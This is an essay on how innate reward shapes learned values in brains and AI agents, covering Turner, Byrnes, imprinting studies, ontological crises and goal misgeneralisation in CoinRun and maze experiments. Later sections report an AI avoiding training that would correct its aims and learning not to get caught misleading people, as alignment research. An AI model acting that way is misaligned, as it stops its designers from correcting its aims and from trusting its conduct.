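Alex Turner (2022), in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, compares the genome to a programmer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will probably learn a concept of trees, but the programmer can't write code before training that will find this concept in the network and count the trees the AI thinks there are. Turner believes that people learn their model of the world in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and that its connections start out random. Even the broad area that handles language varies from person to person. Genes therefore probably can't specify the location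 of the exact neurons that represent "death".

Turner concludes that the genome can't build a circuit that fires when, and only when, a person is thinking about death. Nor can it build one for thoughts about cheating on a partner or about someone's higher status. By contrast, the cells that carry signals out of the eye are in predictable places, so genes could connect them to a detector for cute faces and have that detector trigger reward. Turner accepts that genes help shape the whole adult brain, just as a programmer indirectly shapes a trained network without knowing where its concepts are.

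According to Turner, at least one of three things must be true:

1. The genome has some way of reaching learned concepts, and AI designers could solve the problem too.
2. The genome has some way of reaching them that AI designers can't copy.
3. The genome can't directly respond to most of the interesting things people think about.

Turner favours the third, which leaves him to explain why most people care about others.

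One objection to Turner's argument is that concepts could form in predictable places relative to one another. The brain might learn to detect edges in one area, shapes in the next and people in a third. Turner replies that the brains of people blind from birth divide up their functions very differently. A circuit connected to the area where sighted people have the concept of a person would be connected to the wrong area in someone born blind. If caring about others depended on that circuit, people born blind would lack whatever it contributed, and Turner thinks they don't.

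This is good evidence against a circuit that relies on location, but Turner admits that a circuit might find the concept another way. One commenter suggested that genes could encode a few rough examples of a tree, and the brain could later search for the neuron that responded most strongly to them. It could find "death" through related experiences, such as serious illness and dreamless sleep. Turner thinks such schemes are possible but unlikely to work, partly because many of the related concepts would be just as hard to find.

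Turner put the probability that the genome can reach several interesting mental events at 4 per cent. He raised it to 8 per cent after a conversation, then lowered it to 3 per cent, partly because he had read about a 1950s dispute over pecking in chicks. Konrad Lorenz had called pecking innate, but other research traced it to movements that chicks make inside the egg. These percentages are Turner's personal judgements, and because pecking is a movement, how it develops is weak evidence about concepts.

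### Bodily signals as a link

Jan Kulveit, another AI alignment researcher, replied in a review posted beneath Turner's essay that evolution had built a great deal of circuitry for regulating the body before it produced the cortex. The cortex receives interoceptive signals, which carry information about the body's internal state, and learns to predict them. On Kulveit's account, many concepts form partly because they help with these predictions, so they are connected to the older circuits from the start and no mechanism has to find those concepts later. For example, he points out that just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off the body's fear response.

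Some of this has support in neuroscience. Barrett and Simmons (2015) describe a model in which the cortex predicts interoceptive signals through a network of regions that researchers have traced in macaques.

Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed this point, but said he knew of no evidence that would justify confidence that the genome can reach abstract concepts by this route.

The weapon example shows that a learned concept can set off an innate reaction, but not that genes selected the concept. A child raised by kind, armed guards might come to feel safer at the sight of a gun, because in that child's life guns accompanied bodily signals of comfort. Kulveit's mechanism should therefore work best for concepts with regular bodily effects, such as food and injury. It should work less well for death, because nobody has felt their own death and learned to predict the signals it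 produces.

### What the heritability of values shows

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Turner's argument would rule out far too much. Genes can shape the spine without locating it in a finished body, because variants that build a better spine spread. Miller saw no reason why values should be different. He made this objection in October 2022 in a critique of shard theory, a broader account of how values form that Turner developed with Quintin Pope.

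Miller's evidence comes from studies of heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that is due to genetic differences. He cites a 2015 analysis of twin studies that covered 17,804 traits from 2,748 papers and found an average heritability of 0.49. He puts political values at about 0.4, and also lists moral and religious values as heritable. The heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise as people grow up, whereas he thought shard theory implied it would fall.

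Pope replied that he already expected genes to explain about half the variation in a typical trait. His theory was about how genes exert this influence and didn't predict a particular level of heritability. Steven Byrnes made a similar point about his own tastes. He likes a certain brand of chocolate, a river and a neighbour. There is surely no gene for liking any of them, but genes that affect taste probably contribute to his liking for the chocolate. Byrnes also expected heritability to rise with age, because a sheltered child with an innate leaning towards authoritarian ideas can't adopt them until she encounters them.

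High heritability doesn't show that a preference is innate. Suppose the robots in the orchard fleet inherit taste sensors of different strengths, and plums grow beside a red gate. Robots with stronger sensors receive more reward there and become fonder of the gate. Fondness for red gates would then be highly heritable in this fleet, although no designer had written anything about gates.

Miller's other point is harder to answer. Nobody can fully trace how genes build a finger, so our failure to imagine how they could encode a fear of death is weak evidence that they can't. Turner replied that evolution can certainly favour people who avoid deadly situations, and denied only that it does so with a circuit that detects the thought of death.

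### Training predictors on learned concepts

Byrnes (2026), in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, proposes a way for genes to influence learned concepts without encoding where in the brain those concepts are. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and starts with random connections, and a steering subsystem, which includes the brainstem and hypothalamus and contains innate circuits. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls his account a remarkable synthesis of the research.

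Fear of spiders is his simplest example. An innate circuit in the brainstem reacts to certain patterns of shape and motion. It may mistakenly react to a harmless centipede or miss a venomous spider that is sitting still. Whenever it reacts, it trains a predictor, a group of neurons that receives signals from the learning subsystem and learns which of them precede the reaction. The predictor needs no built-in information about which signals mean "spider". After enough encounters, the word "spider" or a dark corner of the basement can activate the predictor, and its output can trigger the fear reaction by itself.

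The predictor could easily learn the wrong thing. If a spider appears while someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift, the predictor might connect fear with her. Byrnes suggests that the innate circuit prevents this by forcing attention onto the spider, and that the predictor learns only while the person is attending to what they see.

His account of compassion uses the same parts. Suppose you see a friend, Zoe, who looks upset:

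1. Innate detectors for faces, voices and other signs of people switch on a signal that means roughly "thinking of another person".
2. This signal turns your attention to Zoe and, for a fraction of a second, away from your own bodily feelings.
3. The part of your cortex that represents feelings is now free of your own bodily signals, so it settles on whatever feeling best fits what you know and see of Zoe.
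4. A predictor that learned from your own pleasure and displeasure responds to this feeling as if it were yours.
5. Because the signal from the first step is on, the steering subsystem treats the prediction as a sign of how Zoe feels.
6. A further innate variable tracks whether Zoe is a friend or an enemy. If she is a friend, her displeasure feels bad to you. If she is an enemy, it feels good.

Byrnes also thinks that the reaction grows with how important the encounter seems. As a rough formula, this gives

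reward = importance × friendship × apparent pleasure

If the encounter has an importance of 2 and Zoe's apparent pleasure is −0.6, the reward is −1.2 when friendship is +1 and +1.2 when it is −1. Other predictors can then learn from these reactions, so you may want Zoe to be happy even when she isn't there.

The same circuit could make people want to be liked. Eye contact activates it strongly, and when Zoe makes eye contact with you, she is usually thinking about you. Your reward then depends on how she feels while she thinks about you, so you learn to seek her approval, although no innate circuit contains the concept of approval.

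Byrnes is very confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, and fairly confident about the roles of attention and brief empathy. He calls the specific circuits he proposes for compassion and other social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". His proposal fits the finding that rats sometimes free trapped companions, but only those they are friendly with. He notes, however, that rats might instead find certain squeaks rewarding.

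The proposal explains how a crude criterion could give value to a much richer concept, but it still requires an innate signal to train the predictor. A robot with a corrosion sensor could learn to dislike the word "coolant", or a mechanic's description of a leak it had never seen. Without that sensor or some other sign of harm, the predictor would have nothing to learn from.

### Chicks and newborn babies

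In filial imprinting, a young bird learns to follow its parent. This appears to combine an innate detector with later learning. The innate part is so crude that chicks can become attached to a person or a moving box.

In the 1980s Mark Johnson, Johan Bolhuis and Gabriel Horn exposed young chicks to either a rotating red box or a stuffed junglefowl, the wild ancestor of the domestic hen, then measured which object the chicks tried to approach. Two hours after training, the chicks preferred the object they had seen. After 24 hours, the preferences of both groups had shifted towards the fowl, and chicks that had seen neither object also came to prefer it. In later tests, the arrangement of the head and neck mattered most, and a fowl with its other parts jumbled still attracted the chicks.

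Horn and his colleagues also damaged a part of the forebrain that chicks need for imprinting. The damage largely removed the learned preference for the box but spared the tendency to approach the fowl, so the innate and learned preferences seem to depend on different circuits.

The innate preference isn't specific to hens. In 2005 Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues showed animations of moving dots to newly hatched chicks that had seen nothing before. The chicks preferred dots that moved like a walking hen to dots that didn't move like an animal. But they didn't prefer the movement of a hen to that of a cat, which might eat them. A rough detector is enough in ordinary conditions, because the animal nearest to a newly hatched chick is usually its mother.

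Human babies are also born with a bias towards faces. In 1975 Goren, Sarty and Wu moved four head-shaped patterns in front of 40 newborns with a median age of nine minutes. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow a simple drawing of a face than two scrambled versions or a blank shape. Johnson and colleagues found a similar preference in 1991, and found that this kind of tracking declines sharply between four and six weeks of age. Johnson and John Morton proposed that an early mechanism directs babies' eyes towards faces, which gives a second mechanism the experience it needs to learn about particular people.

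These experiments support the first parts of Byrnes's account, since the young animals respond to a rough pattern before they can have learned much about it. They don't show that the genome can access an abstract concept. When critics raised imprinting as a counterexample, Turner replied that it relies on things an animal can sense directly, which he had never considered inaccessible to the genome. The experiments with newborns also measured only where the babies looked, and a face might attract their attention without being rewarding.

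### When the agent replaces its model of the world

A link between an innate reaction and a learned concept can also break later. If an agent's representations change as it learns, its predictors must adapt or become less accurate. Turner thinks the genome can't detect when a person learns that animals are made of cells, yet people who learn this usually go on loving their dogs.

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) treats a formal version of this problem. An agent predicts the results of its actions using a model of the world, or ontology. Its utility function may assign a number to each state the model can describe. If the agent adopts a better model, the old states may no longer exist in it, and the utility function may then be undefined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, and the agent has to resolve it before it can plan towards its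 goals.

His method looks for a translation between the two models based on how their states behave. It matches each new state to a mixture of old ones, so that the same actions lead as nearly as possible to corresponding results and sensor readings. The new state then takes the average utility of the old states in its mixture:

new utility of s = Σ P(t | s) × old utility of t

Here s is a state in the new model, t is a state in the old one, and P(t | s) is the share of t in the mixture for s. The symbol Σ means the agent adds up the results for all the old states.

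A simplified example uses the orchard. The robot's old model contains only food, which tastes sweet and charges the battery, and stones, which do neither. Food has a utility of 1 and stones have a utility of 0. Its new model adds coolant, which tastes sweet but provides no charge. If the robot translates coolant as food with probability q and as stone with probability 1 − q, the old model predicts both sweetness and charge with probability q. The correct values are 1 for sweetness and 0 for charge, so the squared error is

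(1 − q)² + q²

This is smallest when q is 0.5, which gives coolant a utility of 0.5.

That number depends on how the robot measures the error. If a mistake about taste counts three times as much as a mistake about charge, the best q is 0.75, and coolant becomes more attractive even though the coolant itself hasn't changed. The result also can't fall below 0, because an average of 0 and 1 lies between them, so this method can't make coolant worse than a stone, however well the new model describes corrosion.

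Matching states by their behaviour can also fail when two states behave alike but differ in value. If the robot valued plums in the grower's basket but not plums in a thief's identical basket, a translation based only on how the baskets behave might swap the two. And when an old concept has no counterpart in the new model, the method still returns a best match, which may not preserve what mattered.

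Pope doubts that this problem is so severe for people, because they don't replace one model with another all at once. Someone who learns about cells still uses the everyday concept of a dog most of the time. An agent built like this could keep applying its old values while it worked out what they meant in the new model. But it would still need some way to decide what to do when the two models implied different actions.

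### What each account predicts

If Turner is right, researchers should be able to trace every innate trigger of reward to something a fixed circuit can sense. Genes that affect how much people want power would work through simpler traits, such as how strongly they react to other people's faces, so these genes should have side effects. One reader of his essay suggested looking instead for a gene that changes only how people think about seeking power. Such a gene would suggest that the genome has precise control over that concept, but it would be hard to verify that nothing else had changed.

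Kulveit's account implies that concepts get much of their emotional force from bodily signals. People whose brains receive weak or distorted signals from the body should still be able to learn what danger is, but the thought of it should affect them less.

Byrnes predicts, more specifically, that a group of cells, perhaps in the hypothalamus, becomes active when an animal sees, hears or smells another member of its species, and also when it merely thinks of one. He suggests looking for these cells among the targets of the brain's innate face detectors. He also predicts that innate social reactions respond directly to what others seem to feel, but not to what they see or believe. If Zoe is looking at a saxophone, the steering subsystem can't use that fact, because it has no concept of a saxophone.

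Miller expects evolution to have found ways to track whatever mattered most for survival and reproduction, such as predators, mates and kin, regardless of how the wiring works. He also suspects that the circuits behind these values resist manipulation, since other people would otherwise exploit them. If he is right, even a very unusual upbringing should leave these values largely intact. If the values instead depend on rough detectors and early experience, as in the chicks that followed a red box, the right upbringing should be able to attach them to almost anything.

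## When learned values depart from innate reward

The value an agent learns to place on something through innate reward can later differ from that reward. The difference may be a mistake for the agent to correct, or it may be an adjustment the agent needs to make in a new environment.

Learned values can differ from innate reward because reward arrives after an event, while an agent that plans has to choose beforehand. The agent compares plans by the reward it forecasts for each, but it can check the forecast only for the plan it carries out. Suppose the fruit-gathering robot has sipped from a dozen puddles of rainwater. None tasted sweet, so its forecast for puddles is 0, and it drives past them to trees with a forecast of 0.9. If it then passes a puddle of coolant, a sip would taste sweet and earn a reward of 1. But unless the robot sometimes tries things at random, it won't take the sip,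 and its forecast for puddles will stay at 0.

This forecast is badly wrong by the robot's criterion but good by the designer's, because it saved the fuel cell. If the puddle had held spilt plum juice, the same forecast would have made the robot miss a meal, and the robot's experience would have been exactly the same.

### Refusing the drug

Unlike the robot, which misses the coolant by luck, people can avoid a reward on purpose. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes gives the example of a highly addictive drug. Innate reward would favour taking it, but many people predict they would become addicted and don't want that, so they refuse before the drug can produce any reward. Some people also change the reward itself. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and someone addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks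 the opioids' effect.

A value function forecasts later rewards as well as the first one. Suppose a drug gives a reward of 5 now and −1 at each of the next 20 steps. With a discount γ of 0.9, the later rewards add up to about −7.9, so an accurate forecast for taking the drug is about −2.9. Someone who refuses the drug because of this forecast goes against the first reward but is still judging by innate reward overall.

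*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a clearer conflict between learned values and innate reward. A man has been working for years on a disarmament project that he hopes will prevent nuclear war, and somebody offers him a drug that would leave him blissful and at peace with the world as it is. He refuses, although bliss would presumably bring him more innate reward than a life of negotiations. He judges the offer by what he cares about now, so he sees losing interest in preventing nuclear war as a reason to refuse.

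This is good judgement by the man's own standard. But suppose an AI's designers find a flaw in its aims and want to correct it with further training. If the AI avoids the experiences that would change its aims, as the man did, its designers will call that a failure. Byrnes calls this behaviour "deliberate incomplete exploration". He says that whether it is good or bad from a programmer's point of view depends on whether the programmer likes the desires it protects or wants to correct them. He expects capable AIs with aims for the distant future to resist changes to those aims by default, but he doesn't think this is inevitable, since people are often glad to see their desires change as they get older.

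### The case for letting values depart

Work on rats by Dickinson and Balleine provides some of the evidence that learned values can guide action independently of innate signals. In a process they call incentive learning, an animal learns what an outcome is worth in a given bodily state by consuming it in that state. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for a sugar solution. The researchers then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry. The rats worked harder for the solution only if they had already had a chance to drink it while thirsty.

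Another of Balleine's experiments, which Rigoli recounts, tested the reverse change. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for food, and then some of them ate their fill. The full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones while the lever produced nothing, but stopped after a few trials once it produced food again. Burton and Balleine report the same need to experience an outcome again after changes in temperature, sexual motivation and drug state, although Rescorla has published evidence that this may not always be necessary.

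These results show that an action can be driven by a stored value that the body's current need doesn't directly set. They are weaker support for trusting that value. The full rats pressed for food they didn't need until a few bites corrected them, so their learned value was out of date and the innate signal was right.

A learned value can also outlast the reward that created it. Rigoli describes how Parkinson and colleagues taught rats to value a visual cue for sugar water, then made them averse to the sugar water. The rats still pressed a lever to see the cue, so they seemed to want it for itself and not just as a sign of sugar. Rigoli suggests that such values are useful because planning is demanding. Valuing money, for example, is simpler than tracing every coin to a future meal before deciding whether to pick it up, and it works as long as money still buys meals.

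Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield's 2019 article *Where does value come from?* extends the idea of a set point to more distant aims, such as financial stability. Suppose someone has 6,000 dollars in savings and wants 10,000, and the drive is the square of the gap in thousands of dollars. A holiday that costs 1,000 raises the drive from 16 to 25, a loss of 9 that a pleasure worth 2 doesn't outweigh. With 10,000 saved, the same holiday raises the drive only from 0 to 1, which the pleasure does outweigh, so the person goes. A learned set point can make someone turn down an immediate pleasure for a reason that no innate signal registers, and it can also make them skip meals to protect their savings.

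Turner and Pope's shard theory is the boldest account of how learned values depart from innate reward. In this theory, reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led up to it. The values that form this way, called "shards", become active in situations like those in which they formed. Reward shapes an agent's values, but the agent need not aim at reward. For example, a robot that has gathered plums all its life might come to value gathering plums. If it then found that it could trigger its reward by wedging a sugar cube against its taste sensor, it would have no reason to do so, because the cube wouldn't bring it any plums.

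That would be a great advantage over a robot that pursued sweetness by any available means. But the theory doesn't imply that departures from innate reward are improvements. Which values form depends on what happened to come before the reward, which might have been the red gate beside the tree.

The most ambitious claim for learned values comes from a commenter on Byrnes's post, who argues that much of people's moral concern comes from culture and reasoning, which then train their feelings. For most of history, the commenter says, almost nobody objected to slavery, although many people saw slaves suffer every day. The slaves themselves presumably objected, but if innate compassion were enough, daily contact with them should have turned more owners against slavery. People who now feel horror at the suffering of distant strangers seem to have extended an innate reaction well beyond the cases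 that normally trigger it.

### Running past the coin

The case against letting learned values depart from innate reward starts with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs from left to right, dodging enemies and obstacles, and earns its reward by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

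This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a different goal from the one its reward was meant to teach. The robot's criterion gave coolant the wrong reward, whereas the criterion in CoinRun was correct but the agent learned the wrong goal from it. Going to the coin and going to the right had earned the same reward in every training level, just as sweetness and energy had in the orchard.

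An agent with this failure can still have a moderate success rate. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent, trained on 100,000 levels, collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels. But a program that used no information about coins, and just cycled through moving right, jumping right and dropping right, collected it in 55.50 per cent, because most of the coins were on the way.

More varied training helps prevent this error. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the last 20 per cent of each level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues also found that the error became less likely as they placed the coin at random more often.

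*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines how much variety in training is enough, using a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, so the mouse could learn to seek either the cheese or the corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys and used them to open chests. Training levels usually had 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key was useful. Test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, and a mouse that had learned to value keys too highly would keep collecting keys it couldn't use.

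With ordinary training, the mouse learned the wrong goal in the first and third mazes until about 10 per cent of the training levels separated the two goals. In the second, 1 per cent was enough. The mouse learns little from rare exceptions because they barely affect its average score. If the best possible score is 1 and only 1 per cent of levels have the cheese outside the corner, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training may stop once the score is that close to the best.

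Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a remedy that trains the agent on levels where it has the most regret, meaning the largest gap between its score and the best possible one. A mouse that seeks the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a great deal when it isn't, so the program that selects levels keeps choosing ones with the cheese elsewhere. In the first maze, every version of this method taught the right goal when only 1 per cent of the original levels distinguished between the goals. The best version succeeded in all three mazes even when only one level in 100,000 did so.

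That version relied on a program that calculated the best possible score exactly. When the researchers instead estimated that score from the best the mouse had ever achieved, one version did worse than ordinary training in the maze with keys. The mouse rarely scored well there by chance, so the estimate was too low to reveal the mouse's failures.

The method also assumes that reward is reliable in the rare levels, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge. Where that assumption fails, a method that corrects learned values whenever they depart from reward will correct the good departures too. It fails in the scrapyard, where a robot that drives past sweet coolant has high regret as measured by its taste sensor, so the program would give it more and more puddles until it learned to drink.

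### Values left over from earlier training

The CoinRun agents learned from one task, whereas a developmental agent learns from many in succession. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines what happens to the values learned earlier. Its agents moved through small mazes towards an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one goal, and another 96 trained on one goal and then a second, with 3 million steps per goal. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, some of which included a colour or shape that had never appeared in training.

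The agents' preferences were fairly consistent, although nothing in their training had shown them how to choose between two objects. When Brown and Young fitted a score for each object to three-quarters of an agent's choices, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour.

Values from the first stage also survived the second. If the two goals shared a feature, such as the colour red, the agent came to value that feature more and valued the new shape less than it otherwise would have. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the value of the current goal to a target level and divides the increase among its features. Suppose the target is 2, every feature is equally noticeable, and the agent trains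 first on a red cross and then on a red diamond:

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond | Value of red cross | Value of red diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Red diamond only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

After the second stage, this simplified agent prefers the red cross to the goal it has just trained on. The mazes in that stage contained no crosses, so no reward lowered the value of crosses, and the increase in red's value also raised the value of the red cross.

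The full model allows for some features being easier to notice than others. When Brown and Young fitted it to agents trained in one stage, it also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. So these departures follow a pattern, at least in one kind of network on one simple task. The order of training matters less than the table may suggest, because a version that ignored order predicted almost as well.

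### Updating and freezing

One response is to let reward keep correcting the agent's values for as long as the agent operates. A CoinRun agent that kept learning would find that reaching the end of the level was no longer rewarded. But continual updating also preserves every error in the reward criterion, such as the reward for coolant, and a more capable agent may learn to game its users' feedback.

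Another response is to stop updating the agent's values at some point. The agent would keep learning how the world works and could still find new ways to get what it already valued. Byrnes describes goal misgeneralisation as the problem that arises when designers fail to update an agent's desires, and specification gaming as the problem that arises when their updates make things worse.

Freezing all of an agent's learned values after a fixed time would work if agents learned the intended value first and the loopholes later. Byrnes doubts that they learn in that order. An AI that learns from people's reactions may learn not to get caught misleading them before it learns not to mislead them, because catching it is what directly annoys them. Freezing its values early would then preserve the aim of not getting caught.

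Byrnes finds selective freezing more promising, and thinks human compassion may work this way. On his account, people learn to recognise others' feelings when someone is present, and this learning pauses when nobody is. They can still care about an absent friend, and they don't unlearn that concern a little each time they get away with something behind the friend's back.

The same arrangement can preserve a mistake. Once just thinking of a spider causes fear, the fear seems to confirm that spiders are dangerous, and thousands of harmless encounters may not correct it. To benefit from selective freezing, a designer would have to know in advance which situations lead the agent to learn the right values. For the robot, that could mean updating how much it values puddles only in the workshop, where a mechanic knows what is in them.

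Freezing an agent's values has two further problems. The smaller one, in Byrnes's view, is that the result depends on which values the agent had at the time. The larger one is that concepts change as an agent learns. If designers fixed "human flourishing" as an AI's goal, the AI would eventually face a case that fitted some parts of the concept but not others. A person can consult their own reactions to such a case, but Byrnes thinks an AI without human-like social instincts would have nothing similar to consult. The commenter who stressed culture is less worried, because language models already reason about unfamiliar moral cases using intuitions they learned in training.

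Other values that keep growing may also overpower a frozen one. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes how desires about results could eventually squash desires to be honest or helpful. Byrnes's version of freezing therefore also has to stop any other desire from becoming as strong as the protected one. He describes the choice between updating and freezing as "pick your poison" and offers no way to avoid all these problems.

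### Telling extension from drift

Judging whether a particular departure is useful requires evidence other than the agent's reward and forecasts, because those two disagree. The most direct test is to measure the standard itself. For example, an engineer could let some robots pass by the puddles, make others drink, and inspect their fuel cells after a month. This requires choosing a standard and having a way to measure it, which is easier for fuel cells than for human flourishing.

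If the standard is hard to measure, it still helps to find out what the agent values. Researchers did this in CoinRun by moving the coin, and Brown and Young did it in more detail using pairs of objects.

An engineer could also train several copies of an agent on the same experiences in different orders. If only some of them show the departure, it probably comes more from chance in training than from the environment. Agreement between copies is weaker evidence, because agents that had always found the coin at the right-hand end could all make the same mistake.

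Another way to test a learned value is to see whether it changes when new information undermines the reason for it. If it doesn't, it is more likely to be a leftover from earlier learning than a judgement. Someone who refuses a drug for fear of addiction should be willing to reconsider if they learn that it isn't addictive. Seligman went on avoiding béarnaise sauce even after he learned that flu, rather than the sauce, had probably made him ill.

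Making an agent try what it has been avoiding can show whether the avoidance is a mistake, unless trying it changes what the agent wants. The test was fair for the full rats, because they learned from a few bites what the food was worth to them in their current state. It would be a poor test for the addictive drug. A person who tries the drug and then wants more hasn't learned that refusing it was a mistake, because the drug has changed what they want. Better evidence would be how other people fared after taking it, judged by what they had wanted beforehand.
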